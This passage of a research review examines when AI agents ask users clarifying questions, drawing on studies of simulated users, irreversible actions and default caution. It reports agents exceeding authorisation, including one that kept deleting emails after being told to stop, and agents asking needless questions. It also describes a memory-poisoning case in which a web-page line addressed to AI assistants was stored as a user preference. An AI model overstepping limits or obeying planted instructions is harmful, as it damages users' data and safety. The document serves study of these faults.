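Unlike Dong and colleagues and Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, Wu and colleagues tested their work with real users. Each of 201 people wrote a document with one of three assistants: the original model, a model that had only been told to ask questions, or the model Wu and colleagues had trained. Compared with the original, the trained model raised satisfaction by 17.6 per cent and cut the time spent by 10.4 per cent. It saved even more time compared with the model told to ask, which one participant said "asked me the same questions over and over", though some users of the trained model also complained of having to repeat themselves. Everyone had to continue for at least eight turns, so the study can't show whether questions would have made anyone quit.

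*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* gave users that freedom. Its assistant helps people describe an image for a program to generate. For training, the researchers took detailed descriptions of photographs, hid up to 15 details from each and rewarded the assistant for the share it recovered by questioning a simulated user. With a patient user and one question per hidden detail, training raised that share from 27.7 to 78.2 per cent. Without questions, the assistant recovered about 14 per cent both before and after training, so the improvement came from better questions.

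In the preregistered study, 76 people tried to recreate photographs in 456 rounds, half with the trained assistant and half with the original. They could stop answering whenever they liked.

| Average per round | Original | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Words exchanged | 195 | 267 |
| Time in seconds | 534 | 440 |
| Gain in similarity of the image | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |

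With the trained assistant, people got closer matches in less time and answered fewer questions, but the questions and answers were longer. Counting questions would therefore exaggerate how much effort the assistant saved. It isn't clear why people stopped sooner. They may have felt they had said enough, or the longer questions may have tired them.

The study is good evidence that training with simulated users can teach an assistant to ask real people better questions. It provides little evidence about when to ask, because the assistant asked after every answer and the participant decided when to stop. In simulations where the assistant could decide when to stop, it stopped too early and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points fewer details. Training with impatient simulated users didn't help. In tests with impatient users and a fixed number of questions, the assistant trained with impatient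 users recovered 65.9 per cent of the details, while the one trained with patient users recovered 69.1 per cent.

The participants also had a photograph in front of them, whereas many users have no fixed idea of what they want. The stranger with the folder probably does know whether the files should be kept.

### Users who are too easy to serve

Most of the other results come from experiments in which a language model plays the user. *Don't Guess, Just Ask* (2026), which tests clarification in software development, uses simulated users because they are cheap, quick and available for repeated experiments, the usual reasons for this choice. To make them more lifelike, it bases their personalities on real conversations between developers and coding agents.

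Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customer in 165 customer-service tasks and scored how closely 31 simulators matched them on an index from 0 to 100. Separate groups of people scored 92.7 against one another, while the best simulator scored 76.0. GPT-4o-mini, which played the user in CollabLLM's simulated tests and REVOIR's question-answering tests, scored 72.1. Simulated users were too cooperative and showed little real uncertainty. When the agent made a mistake, they tended to change course quietly, whereas people pushed back. Agents therefore succeeded more often with simulated users than with people.

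This could bias the estimated value of asking in either direction. Simulated users who answer clearly and correctly make questions look more useful than they are. But Zhou and colleagues also found that simulated users give complete information early, which leaves less to learn by asking. A model can also learn to exploit an overly helpful simulator during training, so the information-gain project had to use a strict one that revealed details only in reply to specific questions. Otherwise, the model could have earned its reward by asking generic questions.

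The choice of simulator can change the results. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) tested one customer-service agent, changing only the model that played the customer, and its success rate ranged from 67.0 to 75.9 per cent. That 8.9-point range is more than twice the 3.7 points gained by training a model to ask. Researchers usually test competing methods with the same simulated user, so the methods' ranking may hold with real people even if the size of the gain doesn't.

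Seshadri and colleagues also found that, among American participants, simulated users predicted the agent's results less accurately for speakers of African American Vernacular English than for speakers of Standard American English. The agent succeeded on 39.4 per cent of tasks for the first group and 50.6 per cent for the second. A designer who sets a default with simulated users may therefore misjudge it most for the people the agent already serves worse.

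One possible remedy, described in the survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), is to train the simulator on real conversations instead of telling an assistant to act like a user. In the work the survey cites, assistants performed substantially worse with simulators trained this way. But in Zhou and colleagues' comparison, all four models specialised in imitating people scored below the best general-purpose models.

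### The price of a question and of the calculation

All the methods that weigh a question's value against its burden on the user take the size of that burden as given. REVOIR's question-answering version uses a word budget for each message, for example 100 words to read and 50 to write. Messages within the budget carry no penalty, and the penalty reaches 1 at twice the limit. This suits a user who dislikes long messages, but the agent could ask a dozen short questions without penalty even if the user dislikes interruptions. The household test used a penalty of only 0.0005 per question, so it shows that REVOIR can be selective but doesn't show that it can judge how much a person will tolerate.

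REVOIR and Dong and colleagues' agent both look only one question ahead, although REVOIR also allows for one correction after that. They can therefore miss pairs like the two indirect questions about the folder. Training on whole conversations avoids this in principle, because the reward comes at the end and can credit an early question for what a later one reveals. Zhang and colleagues' method can't assign credit this way because it allows only one question.

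The calculation takes time, and the user may turn to something else before it finishes. In the question-answering tests, REVOIR considers five questions and simulates an answer to each from five hypothetical users. For each of the 25 answers, it revises its hypotheses, weights them, drafts a response and scores it. If every step, including the simulation, needs a separate call to the model, the agent makes at least 125 calls before it asks a question.

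With training, most of the work of estimating a question's value is done before the user arrives. The trained image assistant used about 2,700 tokens (the pieces of text a model produces) per round, compared with 5,600 for the original, mostly because it reasoned less before each question. But training also fixes the assistant's judgement of what is worth asking, so it may need more training if a new user finds questions twice as tiresome as the simulated users did. Dong and colleagues' agent would need only a change to the number that represents how tiresome questions are.

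## How cautious current AI agents are by default

How most current agents treat a stranger depends on habits from training, the program that connects the model to files and commands, and the settings a new user starts with. Most don't calculate the value of a question before asking it. *Default conservatism* is an agent's tendency to ask, refuse, hold back or choose the mild option when it knows nothing about the user.

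Agents can get this wrong in several ways. With the folder, an agent might delete everything without saying anything, ask about each of forty files, refuse to touch anything, or empty the neighbouring folder as well. Researchers need to measure these faults separately because fixing one can make another worse. For example, an agent trained to ask more may also ask more unnecessary questions.

### Acting on a guess

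Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, ran a test much like the folder example. They wrote 69 software maintenance tasks, such as deleting old branches (separate lines of work on a program) or cleaning out a build cache, and worded each one in 32 ways, varying how clearly they stated the action and how precisely they named its target. Half of the wordings placed the work in a contained area and half on shared systems, where a mistake would spread and nobody could undo it. The agents could run commands without approval, and a program then compared what they changed with what the user wanted.

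| Tool and model (% of runs) | Did only what the user wanted | Wrong target or too much | Asked | Refused | Stopped without asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 36.8 | 46.3 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 4.2 |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 25.3 | 32.2 | 10.5 | 2.5 | 25.7 |
| OpenCode, Haiku-4.5 | 19.8 | 27.9 | 38.3 | 2.2 | 10.4 |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 15.5 | 32.6 | 31.8 | 0.2 | 18.6 |
| Claude Code, Haiku-4.5 | 21.4 | 27.0 | 44.5 | 0.0 | 7.0 |

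Every combination overstepped more often than it succeeded. The vaguest wordings described the target only as something like "the old one", which fitted several objects, so an agent could pick the right one only by luck. The agents could have chosen not to act, but with these wordings they acted in 36 to 81 per cent of runs, depending on the combination, and three quarters of those actions hit a wrong target.

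The possible damage made almost no difference to how often agents acted, which was in 65.5 per cent of runs in the contained area and 64.0 per cent on shared systems. The people studied by Tsvilodub and colleagues were also only slightly more inclined to ask when a mistake was serious, but an agent with access to live data can do far more harm. If deleting data instead of archiving it left a user who wanted to keep it 1,080 points worse off, rather than 108, the agent should delete without asking only if it was more than 99.8 per cent confident that the user wanted deletion, up from 98.1 per cent.

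OpenAI's Codex-5.1-mini showed much the same pattern. In Codex, OpenAI's own tool, it acted in 47.4 per cent of the contained runs and 48.8 per cent of the runs on shared systems. In OpenCode, the figures were 60.0 and 55.0 per cent. The model seems to have learned the Model Spec's advice against trivial questions better than its instruction to limit irreversible costs.

Agents asked more often as the target became vaguer, but not consistently more often as the intended action did. Claude Code with Haiku-4.5 asked in 30 per cent of runs when the action was clear, 63 per cent when it was fairly vague, and 50 per cent when it was vaguest. Ji and colleagues attribute the difference to the fact that a missing target gives the agent a concrete question to ask, such as which of three branches the user means, while a vague action doesn't. The stranger with the folder has named the target and left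 the action open, so an agent may not ask what they want done.

Agents refused outright in at most 2.5 per cent of runs. The closest behaviour to needless refusal was stopping after an analysis or a trial run, without acting or asking, which one combination did in a quarter of its runs. To a user who wanted a clean folder, getting only a plan for cleaning it may seem much the same as a refusal. The low refusal rate applies to ordinary maintenance work and doesn't cover innocent requests that resemble dangerous ones, which test a model's safety rules more than its guesses about the user.

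The program around the model also affects how often an agent asks the user questions. Codex-5.1-mini asked three times as often in Codex as in OpenCode, perhaps because Codex has a built-in way to do so. A designer can therefore change how an agent treats strangers without retraining the model.

### Answers that come too late

A question can become less useful as the agent works. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, a paper from PricewaterhouseCoopers, measures how fast this happens. It uses 84 tasks from LHAW, a benchmark of 285 long tasks with some necessary detail removed. The missing detail could be a goal (what to produce), an input (where to find the data), a constraint (a rule or cut-off) or context.

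In more than 6,000 runs, agents received the missing fact at the start, never, or in a message partway through. The message arrived after 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent of the steps that the same model needed when it had the full request. The agents couldn't ask questions, so the results measure how much an answer helps at each point, whether or not the model would have asked for it. The table shows the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds.

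| Missing fact and kind of task | At the start | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, using software tools | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Goal, repairing code | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Goal, office work | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Input, using software tools | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
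| Input, repairing code | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.63 |

In the paper's main result, agents using software tools had a success rate of 0.78 when they were given a missing goal after a tenth of the work, compared with 0.40 without it. Supplying the goal at 70 per cent gave no improvement. In one task, the user wanted a file for a spreadsheet, but the agents assumed another format, and all of them had finished the wrong kind of file by 90 per cent of the way through.

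The team concludes that agents should check the goal within their first few actions, but can wait until about halfway to ask about inputs. The figures support the first recommendation better than the second. In the tool tasks, an answer about inputs added 0.13 when it came 10 per cent of the way through, but only 0.03 at 30 or 50 per cent. That is about the same proportional loss as for an answer about goals. In code repair, a goal supplied at 90 per cent still raised success from 0.46 to 0.71. In office work, the timing of a goal made no clear difference because the agents usually failed even with full information.

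The paper's abstract goes further and states that an answer in the second half of the work is worse than none. But in code repair, supplying a missing goal, input or constraint helped at every point tested. Elsewhere, most of the late answers that did worse than none did so by margins that chance could explain. Asking early is still the safest policy, since an agent can't know in advance how quickly an answer will lose its value.

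The team also proposes a limit on what a late answer can be worth:

value at step t ≤ value at the start × (1 − C(t))

C(t) is the agent's commitment, the share of its actions so far that depended on the missing fact. If four of its first ten actions depended on a file format the user hadn't mentioned, an answer at that point is worth at most 60 per cent of its value at the start.

This limit assumes that the agent can't undo those four actions. In the folder case, the agent's single action depends entirely on the user's type, so C is 1 afterwards and the limit implies that an answer is then worth nothing. That is correct after a deletion, but after archiving, the reply "delete them" still gains a remover 4 points. In code repair, a goal supplied 90 per cent of the way through was still worth about two thirds of what it was worth at the start, probably because an agent can rewrite code it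 has already written. The limit is therefore most useful as a reason to ask before irreversible steps, and it exaggerates the urgency of asking about work the agent can redo.

### How often agents ask, and what they ask

The team also let three models decide when to ask, in 300 sessions of office work. GPT-5.2 asked in 52 per cent of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 per cent and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43 per cent of the way through a task, and Claude asked its first halfway through.

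These weren't quite the models' default habits, because the prompt warned them that critical information might be missing and told them to ask for it. Gemini 3 Flash ignored that instruction 100 times out of 100. The paper classes GPT-5.2 as an "over-clarifier", though it asked questions in only about half of the tasks, all of which had something missing. Even with those questions, it completed 3 per cent of its sessions, compared with 11 per cent for Claude.

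All three models have had successors, but later work also reports that models often fail to ask or ask poor questions. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that models often commit to one reading of a vague request. When prompted to ask, they either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to recover the missing fact. In one earlier test reviewed in *AgentAbstain* (2026), ten models asked too seldom, and the problem got worse as conversations went on. In another, agents tended to invent the missing details of a command instead of asking for them.

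Agents that do ask may stop too soon. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) studies agents that turn a person's question into a database query. By default, they often submitted a query while parts of the question were still ambiguous. Forcing them to ask more improved the results substantially, but with diminishing returns. When they asked two questions, most concerned real ambiguities. When they asked ten, an average of 4.8 concerned real ambiguities, 2.9 concerned points that weren't critical, and 1.8 were ones the user couldn't answer. If each question takes 2 points from the user, as in the folder example, those 4.7 wasted questions take 9.4, almost as much as a remover gains from having the folder deleted.

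An agent would do well on a test that counts only missed questions by asking all ten. HiL-Bench, another benchmark described in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, penalises both needless questions and failures to ask for help.

### More reasoning, fewer questions

Models that can reason at length before replying mostly don't use that time to consider whether to ask, according to Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, whose REVOIR method estimates the value of asking. They gave GPT-5.4-mini ambiguous factual questions at five levels of reasoning effort. Above the "low" setting, the model sought very little clarification, and its answers improved only modestly and unevenly. Other reasoning models showed similar trends. The models seem to use the extra reasoning to compose a better answer rather than to check whether they have understood the question.

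Answering without asking isn't always a mistake. When asked who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite listed the actors from several versions of the film, so one long reply served every kind of user. With more than minimal reasoning, its direct answers scored higher than every method that could ask questions, though the scoring didn't penalise length. Claude Haiku 4.5 almost stopped asking when it could expect the user to correct it, which is sensible if making a correction takes less effort than answering a question. Neither habit is safe for deletions, where an agent can't cover every possibility by both destroying a folder and keeping it.

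Prompting a model to think about its uncertainty may not help either. *ACCORD* (2026) tested five models on shopping and travel planning for simulated users. One prompt made the agents decide explicitly at every step whether to ask or act, but this hardly changed what they did. Even the best model met all of a user's wishes in fewer than 30 per cent of tasks.

Part of the difficulty was that users hadn't formed some of their preferences yet. Someone buying running shoes may want carbon-fibre plates only after the agent mentions a shoe that has them. An opening question can't reveal such a preference, but showing the user some options can, which is an argument for starting work early when the work is easy to change.

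### Beyond what the user allowed

Agents sometimes cross a user's limits even when those limits are clear. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, found that agents exceeded their authority in 19.2 per cent of 6,864 runs. The tasks were based on 44 real cases of agents overstepping, so the rate in ordinary use is probably lower. Agents that consulted the user before completing the task overstepped in 14.0 per cent of runs, compared with 21.6 per cent for those that didn't. Consulting could prevent mistakes directly, because the simulated user rejected any forbidden step an agent proposed, but the agents that consulted may also have been more careful in other ways.

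Greater reasoning effort made no overall difference to how often agents overstepped (19.3 per cent at low effort and 19.1 per cent at high). Whether the forbidden act was directly harmful made little difference either. Agents overstepped in 17.9 per cent of runs when it was and 20.8 per cent when it wasn't.

SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) describes an incident similar to the folder case. Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, told an agent to suggest which emails it would archive or delete, and to do nothing until she approved. This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. On her real inbox, the agent started deleting emails and continued after she told it to stop. The instruction had apparently dropped out of the model's working memory as it processed so much mail. Yue had already told the agent to wait for her approval, so a clarifying question would have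 helped only if the agent had asked it just before the first deletion.

### How much freedom users grant

Users also decide how cautious an agent is by choosing what it may do without approval. In February 2026, Anthropic published a study of this in Claude Code, its programming agent. According to The Decoder, new users let the agent run without approving individual actions in about 20 per cent of sessions. Experienced users do so in more than 40 per cent, according to a summary from CFA UK, a society for investment professionals.

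The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (2026) reports that experienced users interrupt Claude Code in about 9 per cent of turns, and new users in 5 per cent. New users tend to check each step beforehand, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something looks wrong. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupted it.

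The figures suggest that people trust the agent more as they gain experience with it, but there are other possible explanations. By default, Claude Code then asked for approval for every action, so part of the rise may come from people changing the setting to suit themselves. People who disliked the agent may also have stopped using it before they could count as experienced.

Anthropic has since changed Claude Code's default. In March, the company's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) explained that Claude Code normally asked before it ran commands or changed files. Users approved 93 per cent of these requests, and the company warned that people stop paying attention to what they approve. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced that new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans would run in auto mode from 14 August. In this mode, a classifier checks the agent's actions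 in place of the user.

Wallstreetcn's *Claude Code倒计时5天默认自动模式，多花的钱A社自己掏*, a Chinese news report on the change, gives the company's evidence. By then, users were approving 97 per cent of permission requests, though this proves little by itself because most commands are harmless. Anthropic also had 1,053 paid testers do coding tasks, and partway through each session one request changed into an obviously dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers stopped it, while auto mode stopped 89 per cent of the same commands. Testers stopped the command about 17 per cent of the time when it came early in a session, but only about 5 per cent of the time after fifty or more requests.

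The testers worked in a purpose-built environment, so they had less to lose than real users, and the company has an interest in the result. Even so, a question about the folder becomes worthless once one user in three approves without reading, and the figures are far above that.

How the agent asks seems to matter a great deal. Users rejected only 3 per cent of requests to run a command, but 39 per cent of the plans that Claude submitted for approval. A plan describes the whole job in words, so users can compare it with what they want, and they review it once instead of approving many separate commands. The agent should also avoid recommending an answer when it needs the user's own view, because the user may just agree with the recommendation. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which 50 professional analysts chose the option the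 agent favoured 86 per cent of the time, although the researchers had picked that option at random.

Auto mode doesn't solve the problem of acting for an unknown user. Its classifier can recognise a command that would be dangerous for almost anyone, but it has no more information than the agent about whether this user wants these files. Deleting a folder after a request to clear it out looks normal and is right for nine users in ten, so the classifier may also allow it for a user who wanted to keep the files.

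### When a stored preference makes answers worse

An agent with a memory should serve a familiar user better than a stranger, but it can also misapply what it remembers. *Remembered as Brief* (Cahyono, 2026) tested five models on 100 everyday decisions, varying only what the model had stored about the user. In one case, the notes mention an attached garage, and the user asks where to put a generator out of the rain. A good answer warns about carbon monoxide.

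With only the relevant facts in memory, the models left out at least one critical point in 4 to 16 per cent of answers. Adding the line "Prefers short, simple answers" raised this to between 12 and 64 per cent, depending on the model. Most of the incomplete answers gave no sign that anything was missing. Short answers still had room for critical points, since the worst-affected model once fitted a safety warning about the generator into 23 words.

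The models had applied a style preference to questions about safety. An agent could likewise let a remembered preference for short replies affect what it does with a folder, even though that preference is not part of the user type. The stored preference also led some models to decide for the user. Some questions depend on a person's values, such as which kind of life insurance to buy. With neutral notes, the models picked an option on these questions without explaining the trade-off in at most 3 per cent of answers, but one model did so in 38 per cent when given the stored preference.

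Memory also lets outsiders influence how an agent treats its user. Cahyono had the models summarise a web page containing a line addressed to AI assistants, and two of the five always saved the line as a note that the user disliked warnings. One of these models then missed a critical point in 93 per cent of later answers, and the other in 84 per cent. One replied to the question about the generator with just "Under an eave or awning." An agent that keeps no notes between sessions can't make this mistake.

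The experiment doesn't directly compare strangers with familiar users, because even the neutral notes contained facts about the user, such as the garage. A model without that fact might never mention carbon monoxide. Facts about the user are useful, and the harm comes from preferences that the model applies more widely than the user intended. In one of Cahyono's remedies, the model first lists what the user must know, using the facts but not the preferences, and then writes a reply to suit the user. In four of the five models, this restored more of the missing content than simply telling the model not to leave out anything important.

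### Cautious in the wrong places

Current agents take irreversible steps too readily, yet they also ask needless questions about minor matters. They seldom refuse ordinary work. Their main fault is that they are barely more cautious when a mistake would do more damage.

Suppose an agent receives a hundred requests. Ten are like the folder when archiving is impossible, so a question has a benefit of 9 points and a drawback of 2. In the other ninety, the benefit is only 0.5 and the drawback is still 2. An agent that asks only about the ten ends up 70 points better off than one that never asks.

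In the tests by Ji and colleagues, Claude Code with Haiku-4.5 asked in 47 per cent of runs on shared systems and 42 per cent of runs in the contained area. At these rates, it would ask about fewer than five of the ten dangerous requests and guess on the rest. It would also ask about roughly 38 of the other ninety, and would end up 24 points worse off than an agent that never asked. The loss in practice should be smaller, because the hundred requests are invented and agents ask less when a request is clear. Changing the overall rate of asking wouldn't correct the fault, which is that the agent asks almost as often in the contained area as on shared systems. If it asked twice as often in both settings, the loss would double.
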